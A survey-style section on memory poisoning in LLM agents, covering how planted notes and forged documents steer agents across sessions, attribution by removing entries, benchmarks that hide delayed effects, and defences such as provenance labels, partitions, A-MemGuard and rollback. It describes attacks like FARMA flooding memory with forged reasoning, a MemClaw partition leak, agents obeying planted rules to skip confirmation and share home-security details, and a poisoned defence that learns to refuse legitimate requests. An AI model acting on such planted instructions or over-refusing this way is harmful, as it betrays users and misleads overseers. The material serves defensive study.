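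Ahad and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, meaning one whose training gave it harmful tendencies. They argue that a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced any series of logs that came from agents with a poisoned memory. This holds only if the auditor ignores the text that the agents retrieved, even though the researchers' own definition of a log includes it. They also overlook an easy test, which is to run the same model with a clean memory. A misaligned model would normally still misbehave, while a sound one would stop.

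The practical danger remains if nobody thinks to do this. The paper opens with an invented company that repeatedly retrains its model while the document stays in memory and the violation keeps coming back. It later claims that field data show 31 organisations caught in this loop, but Microsoft found those 31 companies trying to plant recommendations and didn't describe them as victims.

### Finding the entry by removing it

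The researchers' solution, counterfactual composition testing, looks for the entry without which the harm would not have happened:

1. Run the agents with their full memory and confirm that the harm occurs.
2. List the entries in memory, starting with those the agents retrieve most often.
3. Remove one entry and run the agents again.
4. If the harm stops, report that entry as the cause. Otherwise, restore it and try the next.

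Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the test uses the majority result from repeated runs. It doesn't depend on whether an entry looks malicious, which is useful when a poisoned entry reads like a real policy.

The test identified the planted document in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. In one of the other four, the harm didn't recur when the researchers ran the agents again, so there was nothing to trace. The published rate of 87.5% excludes that case. In the remaining three, GPT-OSS-20B kept producing patient identifiers after the researchers had removed the document. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary in the outputs that had accumulated in memory.

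The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but that is a small sample. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would get the same result about one time in ten. The scores also come from the sixth version of the experiment. By then, Ahad and colleagues had increased the number of repeated runs and replaced a test document that was distorting another measurement. The earlier versions detected between 76% and 84% of the attacks, so the changes didn't change the result much, but nobody has yet tried the final version on new cases.

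Removing entries one at a time is slow. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect harmful memories while an agent is running, points out that this method requires one replay of the agent's work for each retrieved memory. With ten memories and three runs for each result, an investigator might need 33 runs, including three to confirm the harm. The replays must also run in a copy of the system, because the agent might otherwise repeat real actions such as sending a payment.

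The test works best when one entry is necessary for the harm. *MemPoison* describes entries that do damage only in combination. Removing any necessary entry from such a combination would stop the harm, but the investigator would still have to find the others. The test is harder to use when the agent has copied a false claim into a second note, because deleting either copy leaves the other in place and the test may show no cause. An investigator could remove entries in pairs, but with 20 entries there would be 190 pairs to test.

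### What a stored attack leaves behind

A stored attack can be easier to investigate than an ordinary prompt injection because part of it stays on the victim's system. Firm X can't change the note, even if it changes its web page the day after the agent reads it. The bookkeeper who finds the note in May can see what information the agent was using and, if the software recorded the entry's date and source, trace it to the session on 1 March.

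Investigators can also compare copies of the memory from different dates. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues compared snapshots from before and after the session in which they planted the text to identify the entries that contained it. An operator doesn't know which session to examine, but regular copies would narrow the search.

Logs of memory reads can also provide clues. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studied attacks in which an agent looks something up in memory and then sends data to an outsider. A simple rule that checked for a memory read followed by a message reached an AUC of 0.956, which means it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run about 96% of the time.

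Harmless agents also consult their notes before sending messages, so the rule can flag them too. In an invented example, if 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks and the rule flags 9 of them along with 5% of the harmless runs, the operator gets about 509 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are actual attacks. The study concludes that the pattern is a condition for this kind of attack and not a sign of malice, and its title describes the standalone detector as "falsified".

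Such a log also requires the agent to request the memory through a tool. In a test based on MINJA, the pattern was observable in all 80 cases where the agent did so and in none of the 141 where the surrounding software supplied the memory automatically. The study reports this comparison as tentative because it covered too few distinct configurations. But when the software supplies the memory, the agent makes no request that could be logged. The same would be true of agents like HERMES, whose saved notes are in the system prompt from the start.

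Someone who finds the entry can delete it, which isn't possible with a harmful tendency in a model's weights. But the entry may not go away by itself. In *MemoryGraft*, the poisoned records are in a store saved on disk, and every new instance of the agent loads them until somebody purges or replaces the store.

All this helps only if somebody has a reason to look. Gemini's notice gave a careful user a reason, but an agent that checks email on a schedule may have nobody watching it. A planted entry may also affect people other than the agent's user. In the reporting experiment, it affected customers and patients whose identifiers appeared in reports they would probably never read.

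### Tests that start with an empty memory

Many safety tests can't detect delayed effects because they clear the agent's memory before each task. Ahad and colleagues cite ToolEmu, whose 144 test cases all start with an empty memory. They also list the benchmarks AgentBench, WebArena and HarmBench as having no persistent memory.

Suppose a tester gives an agent five tasks, the first of which includes Firm X's page. The agent saves the claim 95% of the time, but the testing software deletes it before the second task. The agent therefore never has the chance to retrieve it. In terms of the success chain, the test includes the write but makes the probability of a later read zero:

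P(later harm in the test) = 0.95 × 0 × 0.70 = 0

The agent gets a perfect score on the later tasks, even though its chance of harm over five real sessions might be 77%. Adding more tasks wouldn't reveal this risk, because each one repeats the conditions of a first session. The same reset also hides leakage between users. If the software deletes User A's notes before User B makes a request, A's notes can't affect B's answer.

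Clearing memory lets testers repeat any task under the same conditions and treat each result as a separate observation. When memory carries over, one early mistake can cause many later ones, so the later tasks in *MemoryDojo* provide much less independent evidence than the same number of tasks run with cleared memory.

A test that keeps memory also needs a stricter definition of a successful attack, because an agent might do what the attacker wanted for a reason unrelated to the poisoned memory. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), which tests agents for chemistry and materials science, counts a case as memory poisoning only if the agent writes the entry, reads it later and uses it as context for its work.

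A two-session test, like those in MPBench, can detect a delayed effect but can't measure how long it lasts or whether small changes add up. To measure those, testers have to keep the same memory through a longer series of tasks. Ahad and colleagues did so for 20 sessions, though a test of that length would still miss an entry if the first request relevant to it came later.

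## Which defences work against which failure?

A developer can stop a bad memory when the agent saves it, when the software decides who may read it, when the agent loads it, or when the agent is about to act on it. If all of these fail, someone has to find the entry and undo its effects. Defences miss different failures mostly because they use different information. For example, a text filter doesn't check where the text came from, and a partition limits who can read an entry without checking what it contains.

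### Screening text before the agent saves it

As the MPBench tests showed, screening catches many commands addressed to the agent but often misses plain false statements. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites another benchmark in which detectors based on advanced language models missed 66% of poisoned entries, often because each entry looked harmless by itself.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested almost the simplest attack possible, using plain false statements generated in a single pass. The statements contained no instructions and weren't designed to evade any defence. The screening step didn't detect them, and when they made up 1.2% of the stored text, the memory lost two thirds of its value to the agent.

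The study measured how useful the memory remained, because a low attack success rate can make a bad defence look good. A filter that rejects every entry reduces the attack success rate to zero but leaves the agent with no memory.

How much a defence hampers an agent when there is no attack also matters, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this by changing only the defence and keeping the model, memory, search method and questions the same.

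| Defence | What it blocked in ordinary use | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitising text | Nothing | 0% |
| Checking provenance | Nothing | 0% |
| Anomaly detection by a language model | 9 of 2,250 conversation turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Reranking memories as the agent reads them | 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% |
| All four together | Not listed separately | 4.5% |

None of the defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Even a defence that never reacts to ordinary text is useful only if it reacts to attacks.

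A filter for hostile text also can't be expected to stop leakage, because a customer's real address and a colleague's definition of "last year" both look harmless. The sanitiser in the hospital study did target contamination, but it often left a colleague's convention in the saved code.

### Labels that record the source

A provenance label records where data came from, which is information that a text filter lacks. Ahad and colleagues, who planted false policy documents in a company's shared store, used such labels to build a defence called Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control (MP-IFC). Information-flow control labels data and uses fixed rules to limit what data with a given label may affect.

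An earlier system, FIDES, already did this within a session. According to Ahad and colleagues, it stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. But it didn't save the label with the document, so when an agent stored a document in one session and retrieved it in the next, the label was missing in 101 of 110 test cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

MP-IFC writes the label into the database entry and checks it when the agent retrieves the document. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97%) and required two changes to the code. FIDES was not designed to work across sessions, so the comparison mainly shows how much saving the label matters.

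The protection depends on the quality of the labels. A rule based on the source would treat a genuine policy like a forged one if it arrived through an untrusted upload form. It would also accept a forged policy from an employee's stolen account, or a promotional prompt from one of the links Microsoft found.

Developers also have to decide how much text one label covers. If a session includes a web page and a confidential file, a label for the whole session has to mark everything in it as both untrusted and secret. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that this makes most memory unusable, and proposes labelling each entry instead. It also marks retrieved memories as data that the agent can't treat as instructions.

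A label showing where a note came from does little if only the model reads it, as Zhan and colleagues found when they wrote the source into each note. Ordinary code can use the label more reliably, for instance by refusing any payment to an account number that came from a web page.

Some memory systems use provenance only to adjust the search ranking, by adding a bonus to entries from trusted sources. In *Utility Under Attack*, the bonus that came with the tested system worked no better than having no defence. An invented example shows how this can happen. A false statement has a similarity score of 0.86, the true record has 0.78, and the system adds 0.05 for a trusted source:

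false statement: 0.86 + 0 = 0.86

true record: 0.78 + 0.05 = 0.83

The false statement still ranks first. A larger bonus for trusted entries would reverse the order here, but it would also push those entries to the top when they had little to do with the question.

Another approach scores the agents that write to memory. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that blocks writes from any agent whose trust score falls below a threshold, 0.3 by default. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to save false content. Its score ended at 0.25, just below the threshold, so it had probably saved a lot of false content before the system would have blocked it. Scoring agents also does little against a malicious web page, because the agent that saves the page's text may have a perfect record.

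### Separate partitions for each principal

A partition reserves part of the memory for one principal. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* explains how to set this up in Bedrock AgentCore, where partitions are namespaces. A developer writes a path such as /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences, and the system replaces {actorId} with the current user's identifier each time the agent reads or writes. A separate policy lists the paths that each agent may use. The authorisation system blocks requests for any other path, even one the agent constructed by mistake.

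If a developer instead keeps everyone's notes in one place and tells the model to use only the current customer's, an attacker can write messages that persuade the model to ignore that rule, as Patlan and colleagues showed when they got around Continua's safeguard. An authorisation system compares an identity with a list of permissions without using the conversation, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording a request. Microsoft's June 2026 account of memory security in Microsoft 365 also advises enforcing boundaries "outside the model."

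The permissions still have to be narrow enough to separate one customer from another. If the support agent's policy covered every path that begins with /support-agent/, the authorisation system would refuse a request for the personnel agent's notes but allow a request for the wrong customer's notes. The customer identifier in the path has to come from the customer's login, through code that the model can't influence.

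AWS accepts some sharing. Support agents may need a common product guide, and a team may want a common working memory. AWS recommends giving each shared area its own name and listing the agents that may use it, so that sharing happens only where someone has chosen it.

### A partition that leaked

Tests of MemClaw, a live service that keeps memory for groups of agents called fleets, show how such controls can fail. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) report the tests in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, which publishes the software they used.

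One test used four fleets of six agents within one customer's account. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its whole fleet and one for itself alone. Every agent then searched for every secret, 192 searches in all. The service should have returned nothing in 164 of these, but it returned the secret in 72 of them (44%). It also failed to return the secret in 4 of the 28 searches where the agent was entitled to it. Each search named the agent's own fleet as a filter, but the service only sometimes applied it.

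The study's abstract reports no leakage between fleets, but that result comes from a different test, in which 80 searches from outside a fleet found none of its facts. With 80 searches, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

The researchers also found that an agent with permission to read only its own fleet's memory could fetch another fleet's entry by requesting it directly by its identifier. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for these requests checked only which customer the entry belonged to. The operator fixed the fault the day after the researchers reported it. In a retest, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

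So a partition has to cover every route an agent can use to reach an entry. A developer who tested only one of these routes might have missed the gap in the other.

### What a partition can't stop

Even a perfect partition does not protect a user whose own memory contains the poison. The false note about Firm X is in the memory of the company that will read it. The purchasing agent is allowed to read that note, so the storage system returns it on request. Rehberger's demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini also targeted one user's own memory, so separating users would not have stopped them.

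Partitioning memory by user limits how far poisoned records can spread. MINJA depends on a doctor and an attacker sharing the same memory, so it would fail if each had their own.

AWS recommends adding an HMAC, a short code computed from an entry and a secret key. The system computes the code when it saves the entry and again when the agent reads it. If the codes differ, someone has changed the entry in between. Such checks catch poisoning only when an attacker alters a stored entry, although AWS says in one place, without this limit, that they catch poisoning before it affects decisions. If the agent itself saves a false statement, the system computes a valid code for it.

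Partitions also don't prevent contamination inside an area that a team shares on purpose. The analyst who defined "last year" as the past 12 months might be entitled to write there, and so might every colleague who later gets a wrong count. Separate memories for each person would solve this, but the team would lose the benefits of sharing.

### Checks when the agent reads its memory

When the agent reads an entry, the software can also take into account the current task and related memories. For example, a note to deal with urgent-looking emails first is reasonable for genuine emails but risky when a phishing email is made to look urgent. Wei and colleagues' proposed defence, A-MemGuard, tries to detect such problems by comparing what different memories would lead the agent to do.

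Suppose the agent retrieves K memories for a query. For each memory mᵢ, the model writes out how it would use that memory to answer, and A-MemGuard reduces the explanation to a chain of reasoning ρᵢ. It then calculates how far each chain is from the rest:

sᵢ = S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K})

The agent uses only memories with a score sᵢ at or below a threshold τ. A-MemGuard saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

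Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success by over 95%, and by over 97% on the hospital agent EHRAgent. The reduction was only "more than 60%" for indirect attacks, in which the agent itself saves malicious content during ordinary use. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that previously succeeded 70% of the time could still succeed up to 28% of the time. They also report that A-MemGuard kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of the defences compared. It requires extra model computation for every memory retrieved.

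A-MemGuard relies on most of the memories it compares being genuine. If it compares five (K = 5), three matching forgeries are a majority, even if the store also contains a thousand genuine entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that exploits this by flooding the store with forged reasoning until the forgeries become the consensus. It reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that insert only a few entries, such as MemoryGraft, but fails against FARMA. The paper proposes a rival defence that combines provenance labels with tracking of how untrusted input spreads.

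An attacker may need to plant only one note if the purchasing agent has no others about box suppliers, because there is nothing to compare it with.

Ahad and colleagues got much worse results with A-MemGuard than its developers, Wei and colleagues, did. In their tests it missed 50% of the planted policy documents and blocked 80% of the legitimate compliance documents, which would make it unusable in a compliance department. But they describe it as looking for openly hostile wording, which doesn't match the method Wei and colleagues published, so the version they tested may have differed from the original.

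Reranking, a milder check, uses a model to filter the retrieved memories. In Bhowmik's test without attacks, it dropped only 2.2% of memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one because the agent retrieves several memories for each question. Accuracy changed by an estimated +0.6 points (range −2.6 to +3.8), so most of the dropped memories probably weren't needed.

These checks aren't much use against leakage. A customer's address may be accurate, relevant and consistent with every other memory, and still belong to someone other than the current user. If most of a team shares one meaning of "last year", comparing memories could even lead the agent to choose that meaning over the one the current user wants.

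### When a defence learns the wrong rule

A-MemGuard keeps its lessons in persistent memory, and any defence that learns from past attacks keeps its rules the same way. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows that an attacker can make such a defence block legitimate work.

After each task, a system called SED (Self-Evolving Defense) uses a language model to judge whether the agent did anything harmful. If so, SED writes a general security rule, stores it and applies it to later tasks.

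Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in material that a Slack agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged this harmful. SED should have learned not to change a channel's membership because of untrusted text, but it sometimes stored a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

After one such attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with 50 of 50 before. It refused at least one request in each of the ten runs. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% of these requests. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so the defence would have looked perfect to anyone who measured only the attack success rate.

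SED also never deleted the rule from memory. The agent's success rate on membership requests still recovered to about 60–65% as the agent went on to do harmless tasks.

This attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, since otherwise SED has nothing to learn from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was also vulnerable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections that Noor and Jiang tried on them. More direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed. For example, the researchers planted false reports of harmful actions in tool outputs, and SED's judge accepted none of the ten.

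They tested two ways to keep the rules narrow. One gives SED a similar but legitimate request to compare with the attack. The other generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule would block them, and rewrites the rule up to twice. The table shows the share of legitimate membership requests that the agents completed.

| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
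| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With an automatic check of each rule | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

Neither method helped completely. In some cases the stored rule had the right exception for legitimate users and the agent refused them anyway.

SED could also learn a bad rule without an attacker. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens. They tested only SED, so it's unclear whether A-MemGuard's lessons can go wrong in the same way.

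### Confirmation before an action

Requiring a person to approve actions can still stop a poisoned memory that gets past the earlier checks. *MemSecBench* measured how many attacks get that far, running 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of two agent systems, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). On average, the malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent later recalled it in 76.1% and based its decision on it in 53.7%. Few attacks failed after that, and in 50.3% of all cases every stage succeeded and the agent caused the intended harm, such as sending data to an outside service.

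A confirmation step would ask the user before the agent sends data, pays someone or deletes a file. The software has to enforce this step, because a planted memory can contain an instruction to skip it. In one *MemSecBench* case, a smart-home agent had a planted rule to share information about the owner's devices, locks, cameras and network with an after-sales group without asking again. The agent followed the rule in all four set-ups that the researchers examined in detail.

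Asking the user to confirm an action works well when the user can see that something is wrong. A homeowner would probably object to sharing details of their locks. But an employee who sees "Order 200 boxes from Firm X?" has no reason to refuse, and a user who sees an account number may not know the correct one. Contamination often changes only an answer, so there may be no action to confirm. An agent that checks email at night must also either wait until morning or act without approval.

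A reviewer can instead approve entries before they are saved to memory. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes software that holds back a new entry, shows a reviewer how it would change the existing memory, and lets the agent read it only after the reviewer accepts it. If the source is displayed, a reviewer might notice that the claim about Firm X came from Firm X. But somebody has to read every proposed entry. To reduce this work, the software can learn to accept entries automatically after the reviewer has made the same decision several times. An attacker's entry could then get through if it resembled the ones the reviewer usually accepts.

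### Logs and rollback

Logs help people find an attack but don't prevent it. AWS recommends alarms for attempts to read another principal's memory and for unusually frequent writes by one agent. The first would help with leakage and the second with an attack like FARMA. A single false fact from a web page would trigger neither alarm.

Ahad and colleagues instead looked for entries that the agents retrieved for an unusually wide range of queries. This separated their planted documents from the others perfectly (an AUC of 1.000). They argue that an attacker can't avoid detection by making the document relevant to fewer queries, because that would weaken the attack. This is true of an attacker who wants to influence three agents in every session, but Firm X only needs the agent to retrieve its note when someone asks about boxes.

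Once someone suspects a problem, the agent has to remove the malicious memory and keep the harmless ones. *MemSecBench* tested this by asking agents to clean up their memory, without mentioning the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required harmless memories in only 56.1%. The table shows averages over the three models.

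| Memory system | OpenClaw: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: clean repair | Hermes: attack succeeded | Hermes: clean repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 52% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 90% | 48% | 31% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst repair rate, depending on the agent system around it, so a company can't choose a safe memory system from a general ranking. The researchers ran each case only once and had most outcomes judged by a language model, which agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The repair rates might be higher if the user could name the bad entry, as the bookkeeper who found the note about Firm X could. If nobody knows which entry is bad, Ahad and colleagues' method of removing entries one at a time may find it.

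Deleting the entry may not be enough, because the agent may have used it to write other things. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should also cover summaries, search indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans and outputs sent elsewhere. It warns that a rollback can only cover the copies someone has found. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, calls rollback the most neglected capability in the work it reviews. None of that work has a formal method for extending a deletion to all the summaries and actions that depended on the entry.

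Adding a correction can fail as well. MemClaw marks an older fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, and this worked in all 90 test runs where the service accepted both facts. But Margalit and colleagues found that the service rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates, partly because "X is A" and "X is B" are almost the same text. It might reject a company's correction to a false account number for this reason. Treating the newer fact as correct also favours whoever wrote last, which could be the attacker.

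When a company doesn't know which entries are bad, it can delete everything from a suspect source. Munirathinam reports that, in his own benchmark, the record of each entry's source was the most useful information for recovering a poisoned memory. Deleting by source also removes any true entries from that source, and it only works if the agent recorded the source correctly.

Rollback cannot undo disclosure. If one customer has already read another's address, deleting the entry only prevents the agent from showing it again. The company can at least use a log to identify whom it has to inform. Keeping records can also conflict with deleting data. AWS's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid but keeps them, which helps investigators but may also preserve personal data that a customer wants deleted.

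### What Microsoft says it has deployed

Microsoft's June 2026 account describes several of these defences in Microsoft 365 Copilot but gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or results from independent tests.

According to Microsoft, classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove malicious input before Copilot saves anything. A further check, Task Adherence, compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted. This should help against attacks like the delayed write in Gemini. But Microsoft promises the check only for explicit writes, and the agents in earlier experiments also saved false facts under a general policy or when they summarised a conversation.

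Microsoft applies the same rules to stored memories as to other mailbox data, including encryption and the separation of customer organisations. Administrators can control personalisation for their organisation and use existing compliance tools to find and remove AI-related data.

Copilot also records each memory update in the organisation's audit log. Security staff can combine the MemoryUpdated field with their other data to investigate incidents or create alerts. Microsoft says its goal is to trace a memory from the content Copilot processed, through what it saved, to its effect on later conversations. The record of updates is available now, but on its own it would show when Copilot saved a false fact, not which later answers depended on it.

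### Defences and failures compared

The ratings in the table combine the test results with reasoning about how each defence works. "Contamination" here means contamination without an attacker.

| Defence | Poisoning by outside content | Disclosure | Contamination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at write time | Partial: catches many commands, misses many plain false statements | Little effect | Little effect, unless it also removes user-specific conventions | Few extra tokens in one test; some filters reject many harmless entries |
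| Provenance labels | Strong if code enforces them (97% blocked in one test); weak as a ranking bonus | Helps only if the label includes the owner and code checks it | Helps only if the label limits where a convention applies | Useful content from untrusted sources may become unusable |
| Separate partitions | None within the victim's own memory; stops spread to other users | Strong for stored entries, if every route enforces the partition | Strong between partitions, none inside a shared one | Users lose the benefits of shared knowledge |
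| Checks at read time | Mixed: large reductions in the developers' tests, fails when forgeries are the majority | Little effect | Little effect; may favour the majority's convention | Extra model use; blocked 80% of legitimate compliance documents in one test |
| Confirmation before actions | Good for actions that look wrong to the user, poor for plausible ones | Can stop a message or file from going to the wrong person, but not an ordinary reply | Little effect on wrong answers | Delays and repeated requests for approval |
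| Logging and rollback | Allows repair after discovery; clean in 56% of poisoned cases in one test | Can't undo it, but may show who was affected | Can remove a convention if someone notices the error | Storage and staff time; repair may delete good memories |
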